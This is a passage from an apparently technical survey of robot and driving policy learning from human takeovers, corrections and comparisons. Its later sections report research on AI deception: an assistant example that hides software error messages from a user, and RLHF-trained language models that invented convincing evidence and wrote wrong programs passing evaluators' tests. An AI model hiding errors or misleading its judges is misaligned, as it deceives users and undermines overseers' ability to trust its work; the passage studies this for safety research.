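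Spencer and colleagues show that a policy trained with human-gated DAgger can copy recoveries almost perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding the situations that require them. For example, the car could steer away from the kerb correctly every time but keep drifting back to it. They also prove that labelling steps as good enough or bad is enough to learn to avoid takeovers, so in principle EIL could learn from a person who has only a stop button.

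EIL was tested on a one-tenth-scale car that repeatedly chose among 64 paths, each 15 steps (about three metres) long. The cost was a weighted sum of a few features, such as curvature and distance to the nearest obstacle. EIL labelled the 15 steps before each takeover as bad. In simulation, it learned from fewer expert steps than human-gated DAgger, ordinary DAgger or behaviour cloning.

The result was less clear when a human supervised the real car around a sharp corner. Human-gated DAgger learned to avoid collisions after 560 steps, 223 of them driven by the human, while EIL needed 1,120 steps, 311 of them driven by the human. But the human-gated DAgger car weaved from side to side, scoring 0.0217 on a measure of steering jerkiness, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the person. Spencer and colleagues attribute the weaving to training data that consisted largely of abrupt recoveries.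 These figures come from one corner and have no reported spread.

This experiment tests the effect of using information about when the person stepped in, not the effect of learning a cost. Spencer and colleagues describe human-gated DAgger as EIL without the labels that mark steps as good enough or bad, so both methods can fit a cost and choose the action with the lowest cost.

That information can also improve a policy without a reward model. In *MILE*, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) model how interventions occur and use that model to learn a policy both from when the person takes over and from when they don't. They report that a handful of interventions can be enough.

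### Learning only what the person wants changed

A policy may already do most of a task well, with the person objecting to only one habit. The method in *MEReQ* therefore learns only the difference between the person's reward and the reward that the prior policy already serves. It writes the person's reward as

r + θ · f

where r is the prior policy's unknown reward, f is a list of features that an engineer has chosen, and θ is the list of weights to learn. In a simulated highway test, the prior policy wanted to drive fast without colliding. The expert wanted the same but also gave up to half a point for keeping to the right-hand lane, so the algorithm only had to learn about lanes.

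Each round has four steps:

1. The policy drives under supervision, and the computer records the takeovers.
2. The current policy drives in a simulator, which measures its average features.
3. The algorithm raises the weight of features that are more common in the person's driving than in the policy's, and lowers the weight of those that are less common.
4. The policy trains on the updated difference in reward. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the weights settle.

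MEReQ can train without knowing r because it assumes that the prior policy chooses better actions exponentially more often, so the policy's probabilities contain the necessary information about r. If the old and new policies have the same degree of randomness ω, the new policy takes the same form as in RIFT and RLHF, with D, the long-run value of the learned difference, as the score. Suppose the prior policy moves right 30% of the time and stays in its lane 70% of the time. If D is 1.5 higher for moving right than for staying and ω is 1, the new policy moves right about 66% of the time. As with RIFT, bad behavior in the prior policy remains if the person never interrupts it.

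The table gives the average number of expert-controlled steps that each version needed before the expert was in control less than 5% of the time. The simulated results come from eight runs, and the results with people come from three. MEReQ normally treats the early part of each stretch without intervention as further expert driving, an idea borrowed from EIL. The second column gives the results without this step.

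| Task and expert | MEReQ | MEReQ without undisturbed driving | Whole reward, starting from the prior policy | Whole reward, starting from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, simulated | 2,252 | 1,990 | 4,330 | 4,363 |
| Pushing a bottle, simulated | 2,342 | 3,338 | 2,976 | 5,298 |
| Highway, person | 654 | – | 1,270 | 2,482 |
| Pushing a bottle, person | 423 | – | 564 | 879 |

Learning only the difference about halved the expert's work in the highway task, but the reduction in bottle pushing was smaller and less certain. In simulation, MEReQ also needed fewer expert steps on average than human-gated DAgger and IWR, which both started from a copy of the prior policy. The trials with people did not include these two imitation methods.

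Because the simulated expert's reward was known, the researchers could also score the policies directly. In bottle pushing, the expert averaged −116 points, MEReQ −141 and human-gated DAgger −158. IWR and both methods that inferred the whole reward scored between −214 and −231. Fitting a reward to interventions was therefore worse than copying them unless the algorithm made good use of the prior policy. Even MEReQ fell to −185 without the undisturbed driving. Scores varied by 30 to 60 points within each method, so the 17-point gap between MEReQ and human-gated DAgger is weak evidence that MEReQ is better.

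### Turning late takeovers into comparisons

EIL's labels are reliable only when the person takes over promptly. If a distracted driver reacts just before the car hits a tree, the original mistake may have happened well before the steps labelled bad, in which case EIL treats it as good enough. Labelling a longer period as bad would include the mistake but also penalise harmless actions.

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) propose Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI) in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*. They assume that the supervisor mentally adds up the cost of the last few seconds of driving and takes over when the total exceeds a tolerance. A distracted or trusting supervisor has a higher tolerance than an attentive one.

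After a takeover, the person rates how late it was:

1. The car made a minor mistake, such as slowing down slightly.
2. It made a serious mistake, such as one that would have led to a crash within ten steps.
3. It was in a critical state and needed immediate help.
4. It had already crashed, or the person could not prevent the drive from failing.

These ratings show which stretches of driving must have had a higher cost than others. Suppose stretch A ended in a takeover at level 3, while the person watched stretch B at tolerance level 2 and did not intervene. A's cost was above 3 and B's was at most 2, so A was worse. If A had instead ended in a takeover at level 1 and B had passed without one at level 3, A's cost could have been anything above 1 and B's anything up to 3, so the algorithm would not rank the two.

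LfDI learns a cost for each step and adds these up to get the total for a stretch. It fits the costs with the Bradley-Terry model, which predicts which stretch in each pair cost more. The algorithm can pair one takeover with every undisturbed stretch watched at the same or a lower tolerance, and the person never sees the two stretches side by side. With 1,000 takeovers and 1,000 suitable undisturbed stretches, it gets a million pairs, but these contain much less information than a million independent judgements.

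The algorithm still has to work out which steps in a stretch caused the takeover. Giving a high cost to an action that often appears in stretches without a takeover would contradict many of the pairs, so training assigns the high cost to other steps.

Many different costs would fit the pairs alone, so LfDI also adds random errors to expert actions and trains the cost to equal the size of each error. The policy then learns from two losses together. One trains it to copy the expert wherever the expert drove. The other trains it to choose actions with a lower learned cost in every recorded state, so it can also learn from states where nobody demonstrated a correction.

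### Interventions and comparisons on simulated roads

Zhu and colleagues tested LfDI with human experts in three simple driving simulations. The car had to travel as far as possible through four lanes of traffic on the Highway, reach the correct exit in the Roundabout, and turn left across traffic at the Intersection.

They also trained a cost on people's comparisons of recorded stretches of driving. To select the pairs, they trained five cloned policies and chose stretches where those policies disagreed most. They collected 2,200 comparisons for the Highway, 800 for the Roundabout and 1,000 for the Intersection, matching the number of interventions in each. In the table, a failure means the car collided, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

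| Method | Highway distance | Highway failures | Roundabout completed | Roundabout failures | Intersection completed | Intersection failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 928 | 34% | 72.2% | 23.6% | 51.3% | 39.9% |
| Cost from comparisons | 513 | 83% | 65.4% | 31.9% | 50.5% | 45.5% |
| Human-gated DAgger | 510 | 85% | 61.2% | 36.2% | 52.0% | 44.9% |
| EIL | 130 | 100% | 61.0% | 29.9% | 48.1% | 43.8% |
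| Cost from altered expert actions only | 381 | 84% | 56.3% | 40.1% | 50.0% | 45.3% |

LfDI drove about 80% farther on the Highway than the comparison-based method. Its lead in the Roundabout was seven percentage points, not much larger than the standard deviations of four to five points. All the methods completed about half of the Intersection runs, probably because other cars often crashed and blocked the road, but LfDI had the fewest failures there.

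The Highway results also show that performance depends heavily on how an algorithm interprets interventions. EIL and LfDI both fit a cost function to takeovers, but LfDI did far better than imitation, while EIL did far worse, driving the fastest and failing every time. Zhu and colleagues explain that EIL treated the driving before late takeovers as good, which made its cost function too optimistic.

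### Why LfDI did better

LfDI received information that the other methods did not. The experts rated the lateness of each takeover, and the researchers recorded extra drives without supervision. A rule written by an engineer automatically assigned level 4 to any of those drives that failed, so this version of LfDI does not learn from people alone.

Zhu and colleagues removed these advantages one at a time on the Highway:

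| Version of LfDI | Distance | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 928 | 34% |
| Rough tolerance labels instead of the expert's ratings | 706 | 58% |
| No unsupervised drives | 833 | 50% |
| No altered expert actions | 381 | 99% |
| Five cost functions combined | 970 | 28% |

The rough labels were the tolerance levels that the researchers had asked the experts to aim for, so they still contained some information about delay. LfDI still led when Zhu and colleagues removed either advantage alone. They did not remove both together, but if the two losses added up, the distance would be about 611, still more than the 513 for comparisons.

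The comparison-based method also used expert driving and takeovers, including the altered expert actions. Zhu and colleagues had tried comparisons alone, which performed poorly, possibly because there were too few. So the experiment tests whether a system that already has corrective actions benefits more from the timing of takeovers or from separate comparisons. It does not test interventions alone against comparisons alone.

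Zhu and colleagues' method also differs from standard RLHF. They trained the cost once on recorded driving, whereas RLHF trains the policy by reinforcement learning and can collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Their setup may avoid some over-optimisation, since the policy also has to copy the expert and can't search new situations for low costs. But it also loses the improvement that such a search can bring.

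Equal numbers of queries can also take different amounts of human time. For an intervention, the person has to watch the car, drive it back to safety and later rate the delay. For a comparison, they watch two short recordings and choose one. Since the comparison-based method also used the intervention data, it needed its 2,200 judgements in addition to the supervised driving.

### How much delay costs

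Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of late takeovers more directly with Humanoid, a simulated walking robot. People cannot control its many joints, so a trained policy acted as the expert and intervened when the learner's actions differed too much from its own. The first three rows show human-gated DAgger trained on equal amounts of expert data with different intervention delays. The remaining rows show other methods trained on high-delay data from 150 interventions.

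| Method and delay | Reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Human-gated DAgger, low delay | 4,165 | 194 |
| Human-gated DAgger, average delay | 3,714 | 310 |
| Human-gated DAgger, high delay | 3,343 | 323 |
| LfDI, high delay | 3,863 | 310 |
| Cost from comparisons, high delay | 3,739 | 324 |
| Cost from altered expert actions only, high delay | 3,587 | 353 |
| EIL, high delay | 2,433 | 282 |

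Human-gated DAgger lost about 820 points under high delay, and LfDI recovered roughly 520 of them. Plain imitation with prompt takeovers still gave the best result. LfDI's lead over the comparison-based method is too small to mean much, given the variation. All the methods approached the expert's performance with more interventions, so these differences apply only when expert data are scarce.

### Adding interventions to a task reward

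For many robot tasks, an engineer can at least define success, such as a peg being in its hole, and reward the robot for achieving it. This reward can distinguish landing from hovering, which interventions may fail to do. But it is sparse, meaning it gives the robot no feedback until the task is finished.

The HIL-SERL system starts from a few demonstrations, lets a person take over during training, and runs reinforcement learning on all the resulting data. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) builds on this approach but keeps a cloned policy fixed and learns only a correction to add to its actions. It uses each takeover to train the correction to match the difference between the person's action and the cloned policy's, and it subtracts a small penalty from the reward at the steps just before the takeover.

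The penalties are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018 points for the last three steps, counting backwards from the takeover, and they apply only to the first two takeovers in each attempt. An attempt earns 10 points if it succeeds and loses 2 if it fails. Takeovers can therefore change the total by only about 0.2 points, whereas RLIF's whole reward comes from them.

Even this small penalty helped with an easy peg-insertion task. The full system reached 100% success in 8 minutes, while the version without the penalty was at 92% after 30 minutes and still needed regular help. When the correction wasn't trained on human actions, the system reached only 20%, so the content of the corrections mattered much more than their timing.

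Iavorskaia and colleagues compared Res-HIL with HIL-SERL on five real robot tasks. Both did well at inserting pegs. In two versions of a cable-routing task, Res-HIL succeeded on 88% and 100% of attempts, whereas HIL-SERL never succeeded within the 45 minutes of training. The cloned policy that Res-HIL started from already succeeded on 46% and 70% of attempts, so HIL-SERL had much more to learn in the same time.

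In another task, the robot had to insert a lid one edge at a time, because forcing it through the opening could damage the parts. HIL-SERL inserted the lid every time but followed the required order on only 84% of attempts. A test that checked only the lid's final position would have counted every attempt as a success.

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, found a similar problem when a robot had to press a bell from above. A policy trained without preference information reached the bell quickly but often moved sideways near it, which risked knocking it over. Their method treats each takeover as a preference for the person's action h over the policy's rejected action n. Alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on a success reward, the policy minimises

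g(s) · (distance from its action to h − distance from its action to n)

The gate g(s), a number between 0 and 1, controls how much the preference counts in state s. Its target at a takeover depends on how much higher the estimated task reward is for h than for the policy's current action. The target is about 0.73 if h is better by 1 point, 0.5 if the two are equally good, and about 0.27 if the policy's action is better by 1 point. Elsewhere, training pushes the gate towards 0, so a correction near the bell has little influence in states where nobody intervened.

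Mo and colleagues tested the policies on a real robot without human help. SiLRI, another method they compared, trains a separate policy to imitate the interventions and keeps the learner close to that policy.

| Method | Uses a task reward | Press bell | Push ball | Move sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OHP-RL | Yes | 100% | 70% | 68% |
| SiLRI | Yes | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| HIL-SERL | Yes | 98% | 36% | 16% |
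| PVP, adapted for sparse rewards | Yes | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| Human-gated DAgger | No | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HACO | No | 0% | 6% | 4% |

The two methods without a task reward did worst on every task. Mo and colleagues conclude from HACO's results that discarding the reward is inadequate for these tasks, but HACO had also performed poorly in Peng and colleagues' driving tests, so its failure may have other causes. Stronger evidence is that removing reinforcement learning on the task reward from OHP-RL itself lowered success with the bell from 100% to 34%.

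This seems to conflict with Peng and colleagues' finding that adding the simulator's reward made PVP less successful, but the rewards were different. Mo and colleagues' success signal rewarded the robot for finishing the task, however it got there, while a driving reward that also scores intermediate behaviour can contradict the person's corrections. The success signal was itself a proxy, because a neural network estimated from camera images whether the robot had finished.

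Another test used interventions that moved the robot away from danger but not towards the goal. SiLRI's success rate with the sandbag fell from 66% to 30%, while OHP-RL's fell from 68% to 52%. OHP-RL's fell less, probably because, as in Predictive Preference Learning, the correction only has to be better than the rejected action.

### Fitting one reward to several kinds of feedback

A robot can also learn a single reward from demonstrations, corrections and comparisons together. Mehta and Losey's *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) does this for robot arms that people can push and guide by hand. It treats a demonstration as better than slightly altered versions of the same movement. Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, point out that this ignores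 how much better a demonstration is than most other behaviour, and that generating the altered movements requires knowledge specific to robotics.

Their own method, LEOPARD, turns every kind of feedback into a ranking of recorded behaviour. A good demonstration ranks above everything the policy has done, a failed demonstration ranks below it, and a comparison ranks one clip above another. The probability that the reward model assigns to behaviour i being better than a set of worse behaviours is

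exp(R(i)) / [exp(R(i)) + the sum of exp(R(k)) over the worse behaviours k]

where R is the learned reward. If a demonstration scores 3 and two of the policy's drives score 1 and 0, the probability is about 84%. With only one worse behaviour, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

Training minimises the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, plus a term that keeps the reward smooth. If the total is below log 2 (about 0.69), the reward matches every ranking, because a single reversed pair would contribute at least that much.

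Brown and colleagues tested LEOPARD on four simulated tasks with computer-generated feedback. It beat the common approach of learning a reward from demonstrations and then refining it with comparisons, as well as another method that combines the two. The best mix of feedback depended on the task, even when the total amount was scaled to be similar. Good demonstrations alone worked best for the lunar lander and a four-legged robot, demonstrations plus comparisons for Half Cheetah, and a mixture of all the feedback types for a simple cliff-walking task.

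The assumption that good demonstrations always rank above the policy's behaviour is false if the policy outperforms the demonstrator. In the cliff task, the policy was sometimes as bad as the failed demonstrations, so Brown and colleagues had to stop ranking its behaviour above them. They also show how an emergency stop could be treated as ranking stopping above carrying on, but they have not tested this.

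## How human errors enter interventions and comparisons

In the cliff task, Brown and colleagues had to drop a rule about how the policy's behaviour compares with failed demonstrations. Every method that learns from people needs such rules, because an algorithm can't interpret a takeover or a choice between two clips without a model of how people produce them. Human-gated imitation treats the corrective action as good driving, RLIF treats the step before a takeover as a mistake, and standard RLHF assumes that people usually choose the clip with the higher intended reward.

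When the model is wrong, the algorithm treats human error as information about the intended objective. Suppose a nervous driver grabs the wheel and swerves whenever a cyclist appears, even though the car was already leaving plenty of room. Imitation teaches the car to swerve, while RLIF penalizes the car's safe approach. Both methods fit the data correctly, but neither produces what the driver wants.

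### When people take over

Teegavarapu and colleagues tested common assumptions about interventions with eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely. Each person supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks while it learned. The 24 training runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps, and people were in control for roughly 40,000 of them. To score the actions, the team trained a reference policy for each task and estimated how close each state was to success.

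Luo and colleagues' simulated supervisor for RLIF reacts to the value of the policy's current action. Real people don't seem to do the same, since the robot's actions had nearly the same value when people intervened as when they didn't. Recent progress was a better predictor, because people tended to take over after stretches in which the robot got no closer to success or moved further from it.

Teegavarapu and colleagues used this finding to build a simulated supervisor that becomes more likely to intervene when the change in estimated value over the last few steps is below a threshold. The best fit used nine steps and a threshold of −0.158, so the supervisor responds more to a drop in value than to a lack of change.

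They then tested how well three rules predicted interventions in data that they had not used for fitting:

| Rule for predicting an intervention | Real interventions it caught | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of recent progress | 61% | 17.5% |
| Poor current action | 45% | 11% |
| Random, at the human rate | 8% | 8% |

The progress rule is the best of the three, but more than four in five of its predictions are false alarms. Much of what makes people step in remains unexplained.

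The rule was more useful for comparing learning methods. Six methods ranked in the same order under the progress-based supervisor as they did under four real people. The supervisor that reacts to single actions favoured human-gated DAgger, and random timing favoured HIL-SERL. Some of the evidence for RLIF and RIFT came from supervisors that react to single actions, so it may not carry over to people. With real people supervising, RLIF failed to learn either of two simulated tasks, although training lasted only 8,000 steps on one and 12,000 on the other.

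### How good the corrections were

Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each action by dividing the estimated number of steps to the goal after that action by the number after the best action. A perfect action scores 1, and higher scores are worse. People's demonstrations averaged 1.91 and their corrective actions averaged 3.16. In 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from success than when the person took control.

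This comparison is slightly biased against corrections. People take over in awkward positions, where the reference policy's estimates are probably less reliable, while demonstrations mostly cover ordinary ones. Comparing the person's action with the robot's in the same state avoids this difference in positions. The person's action was better by that test in only 52% to 70% of corrections, depending on the participant.

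People also often corrected the robot using a different approach from the one it eventually learned. For instance, a person might grasp an object from the left while the robot was learning to grasp it from the right. Both grasps can work, but imitating the correction may pull the policy towards a movement between the two that fails.

### Using corrections to guide exploration

Because of these findings, Q-OIL gives corrective actions a small bonus, which encourages trying them without treating them as the right answer.

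Suppose the policy estimates that the person's action is worth 0.60 and its own is worth 0.61. A bonus of 0.025 raises the person's action to 0.625, so training favours it. If the policy instead estimates its own action at 0.70, the bonus is too small to change the choice. A bad correction can therefore waste some attempts, but the policy should eventually learn from the task reward that the action is poor. The bonus also matters less as takeovers become rarer, because corrections make up less of the training data. Q-OIL also includes a weak imitation term with a fixed weight.

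Q-OIL had the highest success rates when four people supervised two simulated tasks. On three tasks with a real robot arm and one supervisor, Teegavarapu and colleagues report 10–50% higher success than other methods and almost 30% less human effort.

They also used Q-OIL to improve a pretrained policy for a two-armed robot and compared it with the same method without the bonus. With Q-OIL, the robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket on 15 of 30 attempts, but without the bonus it never did. It poured coffee beans successfully on seven of ten attempts with Q-OIL and three of ten without the bonus. These comparisons isolate the effect of the bonus, though the pouring result rests on very few attempts.

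Another test used simulated experts of different skill levels. Human-gated DAgger was competitive when the expert always succeeded. Q-OIL had its largest advantage when the experts succeeded only about half the time, which supports the view that much of imitation's weakness comes from copying poor corrections. But Q-OIL can discount a bad correction only because it has a task reward to check it against.

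### Modelling the decision to step in

MILE, the method of Korkmaz and Bıyık, builds a model of the person's decision into training. It assumes that people decide before they see the robot's next action, by comparing what they would do with what they expect the robot to do. The probability of a takeover in state s is

Φ(Q(s, h) − average Q(s, a) − c)

where h is the action the person would take, and the average covers the actions they expect from the robot. The constant c is the effort of intervening. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero. Statisticians call this a probit model.

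Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. Suppose c is 1. If the jar is glass and the person's action is worth 3 more than the action they expect from the robot, they intervene with probability Φ(2), or about 98%. If the jar is plastic and the difference is 0.5, the probability falls to 31%.

The same formula determines what the algorithm should infer when the person doesn't intervene. If one robot is as good as the person and another's expected action is worth 2 less, then with c = 1 the person leaves the good robot alone 84% of the time and the bad one 16% of the time. One step without a takeover therefore multiplies the odds that the robot is the good one by 5.3. If intervening is much more laborious and c is 3, the person usually leaves either robot alone, and the odds rise by a factor of only 1.2.

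MILE doesn't require a known Q, because it assumes that the person picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q). A difference in Q then equals a difference in the actions' log probabilities. One neural network represents the person's policy and another represents what they expect from the robot. Both networks learn to predict when takeovers happen, and the policy network also learns to imitate the corrective actions. The robot then uses only the policy network.

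On a real robot arm, MILE learned to put a block through a tightly fitting hole with 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each, while the imitation methods improved little. In a separate study with ten people, MILE's model predicted takeovers better than a standard neural network classifier, and better than always predicting no takeover. MILE also did well in simulation, but the simulated supervisors followed MILE's own formula, so those tests show only how well it learns when its model of the person is correct.

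MILE predicts takeovers from the current state alone, whereas participants in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study seemed to react to a longer stretch of behaviour. MILE also assumes that people know what the robot is likely to do. A supervisor who overrates the robot will not intervene while it makes mistakes, and MILE can count the lack of intervention as evidence that the robot's actions were good.

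### What people judge when they compare clips

Learning from comparisons also depends on a model of the person. The usual one is the Boltzmann model, the formula Jeon and colleagues use, which allows for random mistakes. But the algorithm also needs a correct assumption about what people value when they watch a clip.

Most work on RLHF assumes that people judge a clip by the sum of the rewards in it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people instead judge regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. When actions have predictable results,

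regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V(end)]

where V is the best return available from a state onwards. Suppose a person compares these two clips:

| Clip | V(start) | Rewards in clip | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the car speeds towards the kerb, and the clip ends before it hits | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B: the car escapes a likely crash with a scrape | 2 | −2 | 4 | 0 |

Clip A has the higher sum of rewards because the damage comes after the clip ends. With β set to 1, the summed-reward model predicts that the person picks A 88% of the time. The regret model predicts that they pick B 95% of the time, which seems much closer to what most people would do.

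If people judge this way, an algorithm that assumes summed reward will take a preference for B as evidence that scrapes are good or that fast driving near the kerb is bad in itself. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this confusion. Such an algorithm learns the advantage of each step, which is the negative of that step's regret, rather than its reward.

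Mistaking advantage for reward sometimes does no harm. The best action in every state has an advantage of 0 and all others are negative, so maximising the exact advantage still produces the best policy. But under the summed-reward model, adding the same amount to every step's reward doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length, so the learned score for the best actions could come out at +0.1 instead of 0. A car could then get a higher total score by driving around forever than by arriving.

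Knox and colleagues tested the two models on 1,812 preferences from 50 people, who compared short clips of a delivery van on a grid. The participants first learned how much money each event earned or lost, so the researchers knew the intended reward. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to assigning people's actual choices probabilities of roughly 57%, 54% and 50%. The regret model predicted choices better but still left most of the variation unexplained.

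The choice of model mattered most when data were scarce. With about 180 preferences or more, the regret model and the summed-reward model both always led to a nearly optimal policy, but with fewer than about 90, the regret model did so more often. Knox and colleagues had chosen some of the clips to help the summed-reward model, which performed worse than random driving without those clips.

The regret model also has drawbacks. It assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, and calculating V for every candidate reward takes a lot of computation. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that summed reward remains attractive because it is simpler to use. It also reports that the main method of training language models from comparisons can be derived from either model, so the choice between them may matter less there than in driving or robotics.

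### Judges who see only part of what happened

People can also compare two outputs sensibly but lack an important fact. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a judge who sees only part of what the system did, forms a belief about the rest and chooses the option that seems better on average.

In their example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide its error messages. Suppose a failure with a visible error is worth −5 to the user, and one with a hidden error is worth −6 because the user will discover it later. When the log shows no error, the user believes there is an 80% chance that nothing went wrong, worth 0, and a 20% chance of a hidden failure. The user therefore gives a clean log an expected value of −1.2 and, with β = 1, prefers the hidden failure to the visible one about 98% of the time. They would correctly favor the visible failure only if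 they believed a clean log hid a failure more than 83% of the time.

More comparisons don't help, because they only make the estimate of what looks good to the user more accurate. Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy that looks best is not actually the best, the user must overrate it more than the truly best policy, underrate it less, or both. A policy's apparent value minus its true value equals the average amount by which the user overrates it minus the average amount by which they underrate it. This difference must be larger for the policy that looks best, because its apparent value is at least as high as the truly best policy's but its true value is lower.

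Lang and colleagues call the increase in overrating deceptive inflation; hiding the error is an example. They call the other fault overjustification, in which the system makes the result worse in order to reassure the judge. For instance, a successful installation might be worth 6 but look like 3 because the user isn't sure it worked. A very long log could make it look like 5, so RLHF would favour the log, even though having to read it lowers the true value to 5.

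If the algorithm is given the judge's beliefs after each observation, it can sometimes recover the intended objective, but in other cases several objectives still fit the same choices. Finding out a real person's beliefs in this much detail would also be difficult. Lang and colleagues assume Boltzmann choices throughout, which they note is optimistic because real people make further errors.

The same problem affects takeovers, as with the supervisor who can't see the kerb from their seat.

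### Evaluators who accepted more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training could make wrong answers more convincing to real people. They used two small 7-billion-parameter language models. One chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice, while the other wrote programs.

For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements of the same task and a general one trained on preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. For the programs, they rewarded passing each program's two simplest tests, because human evaluators in a trial had often relied on simple tests.

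Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. Wen and colleagues could measure the evaluators' errors because they had a full set of tests for each program and answers from readers who had no time limit.

| Task and training signal | Rise in human approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
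|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After Wen and colleagues trained their models, people approved of more outputs, but correctness barely improved. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. They also wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. When the researchers trained the models on true correctness instead, the wrong outputs misled people far less often.

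Later work raised serious doubts about the question-answering results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, according to a check with GPT-4o. The policy therefore had little chance of answering correctly. The reward models did not receive the passage at all, so the reward could not depend on whether an answer was correct.

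Chandna and colleagues then reran the training with the general reward model, but they supplied the full passages, used a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had fallen slightly, from about 52% to 50%. When they kept the other changes but returned to shortened passages for the policy and no passage for the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. So both the missing text and the other changes seem to have mattered.

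Wen and colleagues replied in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that many developers cut text to save computing power, and that withholding the passage imitates judges who don't have time to read it. The experiment is a reasonable test of poorly informed judges, but it is weak evidence about how strongly RLHF misleads people when the reward model has the relevant facts.

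The programming result is less affected. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if faults like this explained most of the effect. However, the programming test used a fixed rule as its reward rather than a model fitted to comparisons. They did not repeat the human evaluations for either task. They also accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead, as the GPT-4o update had suggested.

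### Which errors disappear with more data

Independent random errors mostly average out. If people choose the better of two clips only 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent judgements is right about 98% of the time. The size of the preference is harder to recover. If someone presses the wrong button on 2% of pairs, however obvious the choice, the gap inferred between any two clips under the Boltzmann model with β = 1 can't exceed about 3.9 points.

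Slips in corrective actions also average out if they scatter evenly around a good action, but differences in strategy may not. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that learns the average steering angle will hit it, and more corrections only make that average more precise. A reward model can avoid this by giving both routes a high score.

Collecting more data does not remove errors that people consistently make in the same direction. Examples are a blind spot, a preference for confident answers, and a habit of intervening late, which Zhu and colleagues found harmful. Comparisons have an advantage here because developers can give judges more time or better information, while a driver has to react at once. But a driver who misses a mistake may discover it moments later when the car hits the kerb, whereas a judge may never find out about a hidden error.

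Optimisation can make a repeated error much more common. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses contain an invented quotation, and judges overrate those responses by one point but consider all the others equally good. A policy that imitated the full set of responses would invent quotations about 1% of the time. With a KL penalty of ω = 0.1, the best policy for the learned reward would do so 99.6% of the time.

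Interventions don't prevent this once training turns them into a score, as with RLIF's hovering lander. Human-gated imitation doesn't search for behaviour that the person overrates. Q-OIL does search, but mainly for task success, so it is most likely to exploit errors in the rule or detector that decides whether the task is complete.

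## Generalising to new situations and beyond the person's own skill

A copied policy specifies what to do in each state, while a reward specifies which results are good and an algorithm then works out the actions. The difference matters most when the car reaches a situation in which nobody gave feedback.

### When a road closes

Suppose a car takes passengers across a river to a hospital. At the last junction, going straight over the bridge takes four minutes, and turning left onto the ring road takes nine. Everyone who drove or corrected the car went straight at that junction, so a policy that copies them learns to go straight. A reward fitted to the same people's judgements might instead subtract one point for each minute until arrival.

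Then the bridge closes for repairs. The copied policy drives up to the barrier, where it has no example to follow. An algorithm with the reward and an up-to-date map can calculate that taking the ring road loses nine points, while waiting at the barrier loses a point a minute indefinitely, so it turns left. It needs no new feedback, because the passengers still want the same thing. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe a similar advantage of methods that first estimate how the environment behaves and what rewards it gives. Engineers can reuse the estimate for new tasks without going back to the data.

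This only works if something optimises the reward again after the bridge closes. A policy that was trained on the reward last month and has since stopped learning will also go straight. Chatbots trained with RLHF are usually in this position, because developers rarely use the reward model to choose responses after training.

The learned score must also be based on results rather than on the old map. If the algorithm has mistaken advantage for reward, it scores going straight 0 and turning left −5, because turning left used to waste five minutes. Those scores were correct only while the bridge was open.

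A learned reward can also do worse than a copied habit. Suppose people compared only clips of cars on roads, and the fitted reward subtracts one point per minute and more for passing close to other cars. A footpath through the park and over a footbridge takes six minutes and has no cars. It scores −6, better than the ring road's −9, because the comparisons included no footpaths and so the reward model never had to learn a penalty for driving on one. A car that maximises this reward would take the footpath, while the copied policy would wait at the barrier, which is useless but much safer.

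### Learning the wrong cause

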